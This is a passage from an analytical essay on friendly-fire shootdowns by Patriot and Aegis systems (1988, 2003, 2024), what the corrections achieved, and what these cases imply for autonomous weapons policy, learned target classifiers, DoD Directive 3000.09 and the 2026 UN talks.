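The Army's main technical correction was Post-Deployment Build 6, a new version of Patriot's software meant to fix many of the faults that appeared in Iraq. When the Army tested it in 2006, Hawley and his colleagues evaluated how well the soldiers performed.

The test also covered a change in who would decide to fire. In 2003 that decision lay mainly with two people in a battery's van and their superiors at the battalion. The Army now added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post and planned to move the decision there if the idea worked. Hawley compares the new center to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser.

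The Defense Science Board had asked for changes in this direction. It wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, and it wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises. Hawley thought the new centre would work only if it gave its staff a better picture of the airspace and they could use that picture before a missile arrived.

Preparation for the test began in autumn 2005. Soldiers completed the scheduled training events but did not reach the performance goals. Hawley's team saw low standards, weak feedback and too little practice at fighting an air battle, which was the unit's main task in the test. During the test, Hawley writes, fratricides were "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections.

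This result is evidence against the corrections as a package, but weaker evidence about any one of them. Badly prepared crews can make good software look bad, and Hawley's team worried that poor training would undermine any judgement of the new software and the new centre. Hawley also gives no figures. A test crowded with difficult tracks should produce more mistakes per flight than a war does, so frequent errors in 2006 don't rule out some improvement since 2003.

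That defence of the software is only partly convincing, because Patriot crews in a war would have had much the same training. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that operators needed more training for Build 6 than the Army's standard provided. The Army had improved the weapon partly by making it more complicated, and the operators who were supposed to catch its mistakes were not ready for the change.

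Army officials mostly ignored these findings in their request for conditional approval to field Build 6, according to Hawley, much as officials had played down similar ones before the war. This time, however, the Army's air defence school began to try out a different way of training units, which Hawley called a tentative first step.

### Later tests and the newer IFF mode

By 2017, Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Instructors used scenarios based on the 2003 accidents and taught trainees how to query the system about a label before believing it. More people also reviewed each decision to fire. But courses were not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient.

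He also wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for. This is what we would expect if crews had only learned to recognise two old accidents, since crews who had learned to question labels in general should cope fairly well with an unfamiliar situation. He again gave no numbers.

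DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, supports his claim about training. Its report for fiscal year 2016 states that training had failed to prepare operators for complex engagements in the tests of Builds 6, 6.5 and 7. The unclassified text does not mention fratricides, so it cannot confirm his other claim.

The same report describes early tests of Build 8, whose aims included reducing false tracks and identifying aircraft better. False tracks and misidentification were the two problems behind the 2003 shootdowns, and engineers were still working on them 13 years later. In ground tests with mostly simulated targets, Patriot did not always detect or classify targets properly. It sometimes selected the wrong interceptor, such as a PAC-3 against an aircraft.

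Build 8 was also meant to improve Patriot's use of Mode 5, the encrypted IFF mode that succeeds Mode 4. At first, however, the software interrogated aircraft too often, and there were signs that IFF worked less well than in Build 7. The Army changed the code and planned to check the repair in an operational test that ran until August 2017.

Even a perfect Mode 5 would not have helped the Tornado if its whole transponder had lost power.

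In that year's flight tests, Patriot's interceptors hit all nine targets, which were five short-range ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and one aircraft. These results show that Patriot could hit its intended targets, but not how often it would avoid firing at friendly aircraft. To measure that, DOT&E wanted Patriot to take part in large exercises with many types of aircraft.

The Army had satisfactorily dealt with 15 of the office's 23 earlier recommendations, and that one was still open. It had also not yet carried out these:

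- improve training so that operators are ready for combat;
- use soldiers of representative skill in operational tests;
- launch targets without announcing the time;
- fly a test against an anti-radiation missile.

The last of these, a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, is directly relevant to the Tornado shootdown, because Patriot mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile in 2003. The test office wanted it to check the models and simulations of these missiles. The Army had postponed the test to 2021 because it lacked a suitable target.

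In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Reports disagree on whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down. If a fighter did, the losses have no bearing on Patriot's software. If a Patriot did, it may have been one of Kuwait's own batteries, and the US Army's retraining may not have reached Kuwaiti crews. Unless an investigation establishes who fired and why, the losses are not evidence for or against any of these corrections.

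### What the Navy did after 1988

On the displays, Fogarty had asked the Navy only to study changes to the large screens and the IFF range gate, so it could have complied without changing anything aboard a ship. The Navy's clearest response was the research programme on decisions under stress, which developed training and an experimental display that could not help crews at sea until the Navy installed it.

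It is unclear how widely the fleet adopted the display recommendations. The Navy's published findings on its most recent comparable accident do not cover whether the ship's large screens showed altitude trends or whether its range gate moved with the track.

A long interval without another *Vincennes* would not show whether the corrections worked either, because most patrols never force a crew to decide within minutes whether to shoot at an unidentified aircraft. Crews in the Red Sea faced that decision repeatedly from late 2023. *Five minutes of chaos* describes a chart in the Navy's investigation showing that Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft there more than 200 times by December 2024.

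### The Gettysburg shootdown

In December 2024 the *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the *Vincennes*, was responsible for the air defence of the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group. It had been in the region for three days when the group launched its first strikes on Yemen, on 21 December. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an American official as saying the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

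Commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, called his superiors to voice concern and later said the switch had surprised him. As the jets returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard the *Gettysburg* came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed.

Two F/A-18s were still on their way in. The ship's systems showed them as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. At 23:25 GMT on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea), the cruiser fired at the first, which was serving as a tanker. Its pilot and weapons officer saw the launch and assumed the target was a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them, and both survived.

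The second jet had refueled from the first shortly before. Its crew saw the explosion and then, about a minute after the first launch, another missile coming toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and decided to wait a moment before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) puts the distance at about 100 feet. The *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

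Others in the strike group had signs of the mistake almost at once. At 23:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so by then a cease-fire order could have protected only aircraft still in the air. Investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, but he would have had to act extremely quickly.

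### The equipment faults

The most serious fault was in the ship's IFF. According to crew members' descriptions from the investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies sometimes did not appear, and IFF data did not match the tracks from a network that ships use to share radar measurements. The ship was therefore unable to make proper use of the replies, whereas in the Tornado case the aircraft had probably been unable to reply at all.

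Link 16, the data network that connects American ships and aircraft, had also been failing for weeks. It went down at about 18:00 that evening and came back just after 21:00, more than two hours before the shootdown. But there were still problems with the messages that friendly aircraft send over the link to report their position and identity, and the investigation lists these problems among the ship's deficiencies.

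Two further gaps in radar coverage left the crew with less time to follow the returning jets. The *Gettysburg* had deliberately reduced the coverage of its main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The group's radar aircraft, an E-2D Hawkeye, was having trouble with its radar.

The Navy's own summary omits all of this. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make an error. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown.

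Navy officials were more open with reporters. One told TWZ that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, and that the Navy had worked with contractors to correct the software. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on deficiencies in Aegis. So a fault in software that helps crews tell friends from enemies was present across the fleet while more than 30 ships took part in sustained combat. By the definitions in the 2012 safety standard, readouts of this kind would probably receive one of the two highest criticality rankings, but whatever analysis they had received did not keep this fault out of the fleet.

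### The training and command failures

The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. Before the deployment, planners had scheduled ten days of joint sailing, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two. One member of the group told investigators that they had never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

The cruiser's crew did not help plan the strikes on 21 December, though they were responsible for the group's air defence. Many of those on watch did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The plan for the carrier's aircraft to help defend the group had not reached every unit involved. The watch in the combat information center changed while the aircraft were returning, and the sailors who took over did not know that the IFF was faulty.

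The crew's ignorance of the IFF fault may have mattered as much as the fault itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 friendly jets are near the ship for every incoming missile, and that missiles never answer an IFF interrogation. If working IFF gets no reply from one friendly jet in 100, there are 0.2 silent jets for each missile, and a silent track has about an 83% chance of being a missile. If the IFF is broken and gets no reply from half of them, there are ten silent jets for each missile, and the chance falls to about 9%. A crew that wrongly believes its IFF is working will still treat silence as strong evidence of an attack. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

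This makes it hard to divide the blame between machines and people. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Task & Purpose that the equipment faults kept the ship from tracking friendly aircraft properly and that the people on watch were not adequately trained. He concluded that someone could have prevented the order to fire. The investigators found that people across the strike group had the information and the time to prevent the accident.

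If they were right, repairing the IFF would have been enough to prevent this shootdown. A crew that knew about the fault could also have prevented it by disregarding the lack of an IFF reply and asking the carrier whether it still had aircraft to recover. The repair is more dependable, because relying on the crew would have required someone to report the fault, the next watch to hear about it and the captain to keep it in mind during an attack.

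### How the accident compares with 1988 and 2003

The *Gettysburg* and the *Vincennes* had much the same weapon, and in both cases a captain with a poor grasp of the air picture fired at an aircraft that was no threat. The two crews had quite different information available to them.

| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and mistaken identity | Airliner taken for an F-14 | Two F/A-18s taken for cruise missiles |
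| IFF | Stored replies were correct, but an operator read a false military code | Intermittent faults that the new watch did not know about |
| Data link | Gave the airliner a new track number | Frequent failures over several weeks |
| Air attack that day | None | Cruise missiles and drones |
| Warning from within | One officer suggested a commercial aircraft | Investigators found too little forceful backup |
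| Action against the captain | None | Relieved of command |

The corrections that Fogarty and Crowe wanted would have helped a crew read accurate data, but on the *Gettysburg* part of the data was missing. The 2024 shootdown is therefore a better test of the training that followed the 1988 recommendations than of whether the Navy carried out the ones about displays, and it does not show that those were wrong. The Navy had spent years studying how expectation misleads crews under stress, and in 2024 a crew again interpreted ambiguous tracks as the missile attack it expected.

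In some ways the Tornado is the closer match. It too was returning to base after a mission and gave no usable IFF reply, and the crew that shot it down had recently dealt with real missiles and lacked a good picture of friendly traffic. The Defense Science Board had urged the services to repair IFF and to protect returning aircraft with safe corridors. Twenty years later, the identification of returning jets and the procedures for bringing them back both failed on the same night. However, Patriot's software had labeled the Tornado a missile, while the public accounts of the *Gettysburg* describe the missile identification as the crew's belief and do not indicate that Aegis recommended it.

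The comparison also weakens one hope behind the Army's Fire Coordination Center. Its designers wanted it to resemble an Aegis cruiser's combat information center, with more people and information than two operators in a van. The *Gettysburg* had such a center, but its team could not help the captain regain his understanding of the situation. Extra people are a safeguard only if they know something the person deciding does not and tell him.

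The Navy treated the two captains differently. In 1988 Fogarty recommended no action against anyone. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) compared this with a friendly-fire disaster at Gela, Sicily, in the Second World War, after which General Matthew Ridgway judged responsibility too divided to justify punishment. After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, investigators faulted Hodges's decision to fire, and the Navy relieved him in January 2025. Officials said they had also taken other action but refused to describe it, and censors removed the details from the published investigation.

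Relieving a captain does not fix a fleet-wide software fault or give a cruiser more time with its carrier. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame for these problems. According to *Five minutes of chaos*, he wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk the strike group's equipment and level of training had created. Some of the aircrew's accounts reached social media, and investigators learned that the aircrew were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent a repeat.

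The Navy's corrections since then include the software repairs and 15 training initiatives. The investigating admiral also advised sending his report to dozens of Navy units and commands. Doing so would improve on the Army's record with Patriot, where assessments of human performance never mentioned the *Vincennes*. The investigation also supplies a testable prediction. On a ship with repaired IFF, returning friendly aircraft should rarely appear as unknown, and when the equipment fails, the sailors on watch should know before they have to decide whether to fire.

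## From three shootdowns to claims about autonomous weapons

The *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns have led writers on autonomous weapons to four conclusions that nobody could act on all at once: that people need more control over engagements, that people cannot reliably supervise fast automation, that complex weapons will always produce such accidents, and that machines should decide more because the machines' data were right.

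A shootdown is direct evidence about autonomous weapons only if a machine chose the target. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets using sensor processing rather than human input. On Hawley's account, only the F/A-18 shootdown fits that description, because a person fired on the airliner and probably on the Tornado. The airliner and Tornado shootdowns are better evidence about things a weapon is used with, such as labels, displays and training.

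### More control for people

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq was largely automatic.
2. Under that protocol, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft.
3. Operators with more control over each engagement would have stopped some mistaken shots.
4. Patriot operators therefore need more control.

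The third premise is plausible for the F/A-18, because in semi-automatic mode someone would have had to approve the shot after the launchers were ready. It is weaker for the Tornado, because the crew in Kuwait probably had the final say and chose to fire. Another approval step would not have given them the time or independent information they lacked. The Defense Science Board also limited its conclusion, accepting that heavy missile attacks call for a largely automatic protocol.

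Campaigners for a treaty want binding limits on autonomous weapons in general, partly on moral grounds. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), wants life-and-death decisions "never handed over to machines". No accident record could refute that principle, because it would still apply to a machine that made fewer mistakes than people. But campaigners also make the empirical claim that human control protects civilians. Flight 655 counts against that claim, since 290 civilians died in an engagement that people controlled from start to finish, although one such case cannot show that machines would do better on average.

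### People as supervisors

Hawley argues that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation", because people are poor at monitoring a machine that is usually right and stepping in when it is wrong.

Hawley describes current systems as being in a "dangerous middle ground", too unreliable to run alone and too fast for people to correct. If he is right, the Defense Science Board's remedy will often fail, and the standard assurance that an operator can override the machine will often be wrong.

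He bases his generalisation on research into automated flight controls and on accidents with self-driving cars, as well as on the two Patriot shootdowns. His argument is weakest on training. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, which suggests that a well-trained crew could make a difference, yet he also says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work. The Army could narrow the question by showing the same false tracks to ordinary crews and to experts with many hours of practice on difficult cases. If the experts also approved most of the false tracks, the problem would lie in the job itself, but if they rejected most of them, the Army's training would deserve more of the blame.

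Hawley still accepts automation against mass missile attacks, on three conditions. Users must learn from experience when the system is fallible, crews must build expertise on hard cases, and developers must be able to change the design after seeing people use it. These conditions have little to do with who fires the weapon, so an extra approval step would satisfy none of them.

### Accidents that complex systems produce

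Hawley also calls the Patriot fratricides "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that when a system's parts interact in complicated ways, and so quickly that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in, some combination of small failures will eventually cause an accident that nobody foresaw. By this argument, Patriot is such a system, so accidents like these are inevitable. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, has applied the same idea to autonomous weapons.

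The F/A-18 shootdown fits the theory well. According to Hawley, radar interference, automatic mode and the standby rule combined to launch a missile that nobody had decided to fire. The standby rule was a safety measure, but it also created a new way to make a mistake.

The Tornado shootdown is weaker evidence that accidents are unforeseeable, because its main causes were already known. Operational tests had shown that Patriot mislabelled tracks, and exercises had shown that encrypted IFF was unreliable, so people could have foreseen the accident.

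Calling an accident "inevitable" also leaves out how often accidents will happen. If each observation of a friendly aircraft carries a small, independent probability *p* of a mistaken shot, the probability of at least one in *n* observations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows for any *p* above zero. With 2.5 million observations, roughly the upper figure for Iraq in 2003, a rate of one in a million gives a 92% chance of at least one shootdown. A rate of one in 100 million gives about 2.5%. A system with either rate will have an accident if it runs long enough, but a commander would have good reason to prefer the one with the lower rate.

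Hawley's examples weaken the strong version of the theory. He contrasts Patriot units with "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks, which handle complex and unpredictable work with few serious failures. If those organisations succeed, a system's structure alone does not determine how often it fails. The contrast has limits, though, because the *Gettysburg* shot down a jet from the carrier it was protecting.

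### The case for more automation

The *Vincennes* case seems to support the opposite conclusion. The ship's computers measured the airliner correctly, but the crew misreported the measurements. By this argument, a machine acting on the recorded data would not have fired on the aircraft.

The last step requires a rule for turning data into a decision, and Aegis had no such rule for telling an airliner from a fighter. Crowe's reasoning shows how easily a designer could have written a bad one. He thought the aircraft's origin, course and silence made it a threat even if the data were correct. A computer using those criteria would also have fired, and might have fired at 20 miles, where Rogers held back.

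The evidence from the *Vincennes* better supports automating the checks. Without choosing targets, a computer could have displayed the altitude trend, as Crowe suggested, and also warned the crew when a spoken report contradicted the radar.

Applied to all three shootdowns, the proposed changes have quite different effects.

| Change | Flight 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each shot | No change | Probably no change | One more chance to stop it |
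| The person approving has independent information | Could have helped | Likely to have helped | Likely to have helped, unless it came from another Patriot radar |
| The machine fires by its own criteria | Depends on the criteria | Same loss, perhaps sooner | No change, on Hawley's account |

Independent information is the only change in the table that might have helped in every case.

### What a few failures can support

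All these arguments rely on accidents, which are a biased sample. Suppose that supervised systems produce 50 false missile tracks in a war and that crews reject 48 of them. Only the other two lead to inquiries. Investigators would find that the operator accepted a false track in every case, even though operators had caught 96% of the errors. CNAS is right that humans were "in the loop" in both Patriot shootdowns, but that doesn't show how often a human in the loop helps.

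Crews in Iraq probably caught some false tracks, since most of those that the reporter Robert Riggs described evidently did not lead to a launch. Nobody has published how many they caught.

Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles in 2003, and anyone arguing for slower engagements has to account for them. But we can't credit automation with all nine, because crews in semi-automatic mode might have hit some of them too. To measure what automation contributed, researchers would need to know how much time was available in each engagement and estimate how quickly a crew could have acted without it. They would also need to know how many friendly aircraft each mode put at risk, since even a low error rate produces many mistakes when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles.

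Secrecy affects which lessons look convincing, because far more is public about the *Vincennes* crew than about Patriot's software. The most detailed public account of Patriot's operators comes from a psychologist who studies operators. A reader could easily conclude that the *Vincennes* was a human failure and Patriot a failure of people supervising machines, partly because the public can examine those aspects. If the Army released the logs, the explanation might shift toward either the software or the crew.

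Hindsight also makes the shootdowns hard to judge. Hawley raised this objection when an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director near Karbala, but it applies to his own warnings too. He writes that specialists in human performance predict the kinds of error well, but their timing and number very poorly. A prediction that some crew will one day trust a machine too much is almost certain to come true. A buyer choosing between two weapon designs needs to know how often each kind of error will happen.

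The cases are still useful, because a single accident can disprove a claim that something cannot happen, such as the belief that Patriot would never confuse an aircraft with a missile. An accident can also reveal a mechanism, like the way a "ready" order turned into a launch, and engineers can then inspect the designs of other weapons for the same mechanism. But three accidents are not enough to estimate an accident rate for autonomous weapons in general, still less to compare it with the rate for weapons under full human control.

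### Weapons that learn to recognise targets

Engineers wrote Patriot's criteria by hand. For a learned classifier, they collect labeled examples, such as images of tanks and trucks, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A large classifier may have millions of these numbers, but no line of code with a rule that a steep dive counts as a missile.

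The RAF Board's main software remedy was to tighten Patriot's criteria. An engineer could read the rule, notice that returning fighters met it and add a minimum speed. With a learned classifier, the engineer has to find the error by testing, retrain with suitable examples added, then check that the new version has not become worse at something else.

The amount of testing a classifier needs depends heavily on its input. Suppose a learned classifier uses only four flight measurements: speed, altitude, dive angle and heading. Dividing each into 100 steps gives 100 million combinations. A computer could run all of them, so the classifier would be fairly easy to examine. But a small black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Testers can try only a tiny sample of these, and may miss a situation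 that matters in the next war.

A classifier trained on examples of missiles and friendly aircraft could also distinguish them more precisely than Patriot's broad criteria did. This would have helped the Tornado only if the examples included fighters descending steeply with silent transponders. If the training data came from exercises in which every transponder worked, the classifier might have learned the same mistake, that no reply means a missile.

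Readable criteria did not prevent the Tornado shootdown. Army specialists could have read the rule before the war, but nobody narrowed it in time. Readability makes a correction possible, but someone still has to check the rule and have the authority to change it. Engineers can give a learned classifier some of this advantage by adding a written rule, such as one that rejects any missile label on a track below a certain speed. This works when a simple measurement separates friend from enemy, but it would not help much with a camera that has to tell an ambulance from an army truck.

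Other lessons carry over largely unchanged. Operators can trust a learned label too much or mistake one mode for another, and missing data can still look like evidence of an enemy. An operator who sees only the classifier's output depends on it at least as much as the crew in Kuwait depended on Patriot's software, so a safety programme should not count that operator as a strong safeguard. Some future weapons will also closely resemble Patriot. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports a defence official's statement that not all autonomous weapons will use AI, though its role is likely to grow.

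US software safety guidance covers learned classifiers only in part. The 2012 system safety standard applies to them as software, and a classifier that could cause a death would probably receive ranking 1 or 2. But the standard's software tables do not mention training data. A learned classifier can mistake fighters for missiles even when the program that runs it is short and free of errors, so checking the code would reveal much less than it did for Patriot's clock at Dhahran. Requirements analysis is still useful, because it can force someone to list the friendly aircraft that the classifier must recognise.

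Newer Pentagon guidance deals mostly with a different problem, which is how developers use AI to write programs. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A hand-written program containing a badly trained target classifier could satisfy both rules.

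The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered intelligence and defence officials to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national security AI. It defines "reliability" as performing as required under given conditions, and "robustness" as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. By these definitions, Patriot's rule may have been reliable in the Tornado case, since it labelled tracks as its designers required, but it was not robust in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

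Military projects also differ in how well they follow existing AI guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigated Dhahran under an earlier name, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring is especially important for learned classifiers, because field data may be the only way to discover situations missing from the training examples. Field recordings also revealed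 Patriot's clock error.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The update lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

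Several provisions of the directive address problems that the Patriot and *Vincennes* shootdowns exposed, though it names neither. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for clear feedback on the system's status and requires displays that trained operators can easily understand, for example by showing which actions the system will take and which the operator must take. A command post display that met these requirements would have warned the tactical director near Karbala that readying a launcher would fire it.

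The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 edition's definition of an "unintended engagement", which covers harm to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". The causes it lists include unanticipated battlefield situations. This definition fits the Patriot shootdowns better than the safety standard's older language about accidental death. Flight 655 is still hard to classify, because Rogers intended to hit that aircraft but not an airliner.

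The Department of Defense's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or very heavy attacks and select only materiel targets. Patriot's automatic mode largely fits that exemption. In Iraq, however, Patriot operated in a mode meant for heavy attacks, even though the war involved few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. Because the exemption depends on a weapon's purpose, it can still apply when the weapon's surroundings have changed.

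President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and no public report of a new edition had appeared by early December. The 2023 text therefore still seems to be in force, although the Pentagon could have revised it without an announcement.

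Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity here than change". Whether he is right will depend on the details of the new directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions, because people still use "autonomous" in conflicting ways, as reporters did after the Tornado shootdown. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. The F/A-18 case supports that idea, since two batteries and a command centre reinforced one another's mistake and no single battery could explain the result.

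Congress may write part of the Pentagon's policy into statute, which would stop a defence secretary from changing that part by rewriting a directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a defence bill that would make the human judgement requirement law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed rules for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*.

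*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report in NDTV, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that also points towards more automation. The doctrine foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them, and says the speed of future war "may require" completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Even if that remains true, Hawley says people are bad at monitoring fast machines. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for guidelines, but does not supply them.

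The same tension appears in defence against drones, a task that resembles Patriot's. In a September 2026 memo, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. The memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The missing data link in Kuwait was such a change, but a review could have considered it only if someone had reported it. The memo also says that a delivered system succeeds only when trained people can use it safely, which is close to Hawley's view.

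These rules will soon apply to many more weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for unmanned weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

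UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The month before, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

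The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Patriot's category is unclear. In automatic mode it targets missiles and aircraft, so a ban on targeting people directly would probably not cover it, even though the two friendly aircraft it shot down had crews. Whether it is unpredictable depends on who is predicting, since an engineer who knew its classification criteria could have calculated that a diving fighter with a silent transponder would look like a missile, but the crew in Kuwait did not expect it.

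Restricting where and when crews may use automatic fire would be more useful for such weapons than a test of predictability alone. The restriction could bar automatic engagement when many friendly or civil aircraft are flying and few missiles are likely, and allow it during a heavy missile attack. But commanders would have to decide which situation they were in and change modes as it developed, and the F/A-18 shootdown began when a director lost track of which mode his batteries were in.
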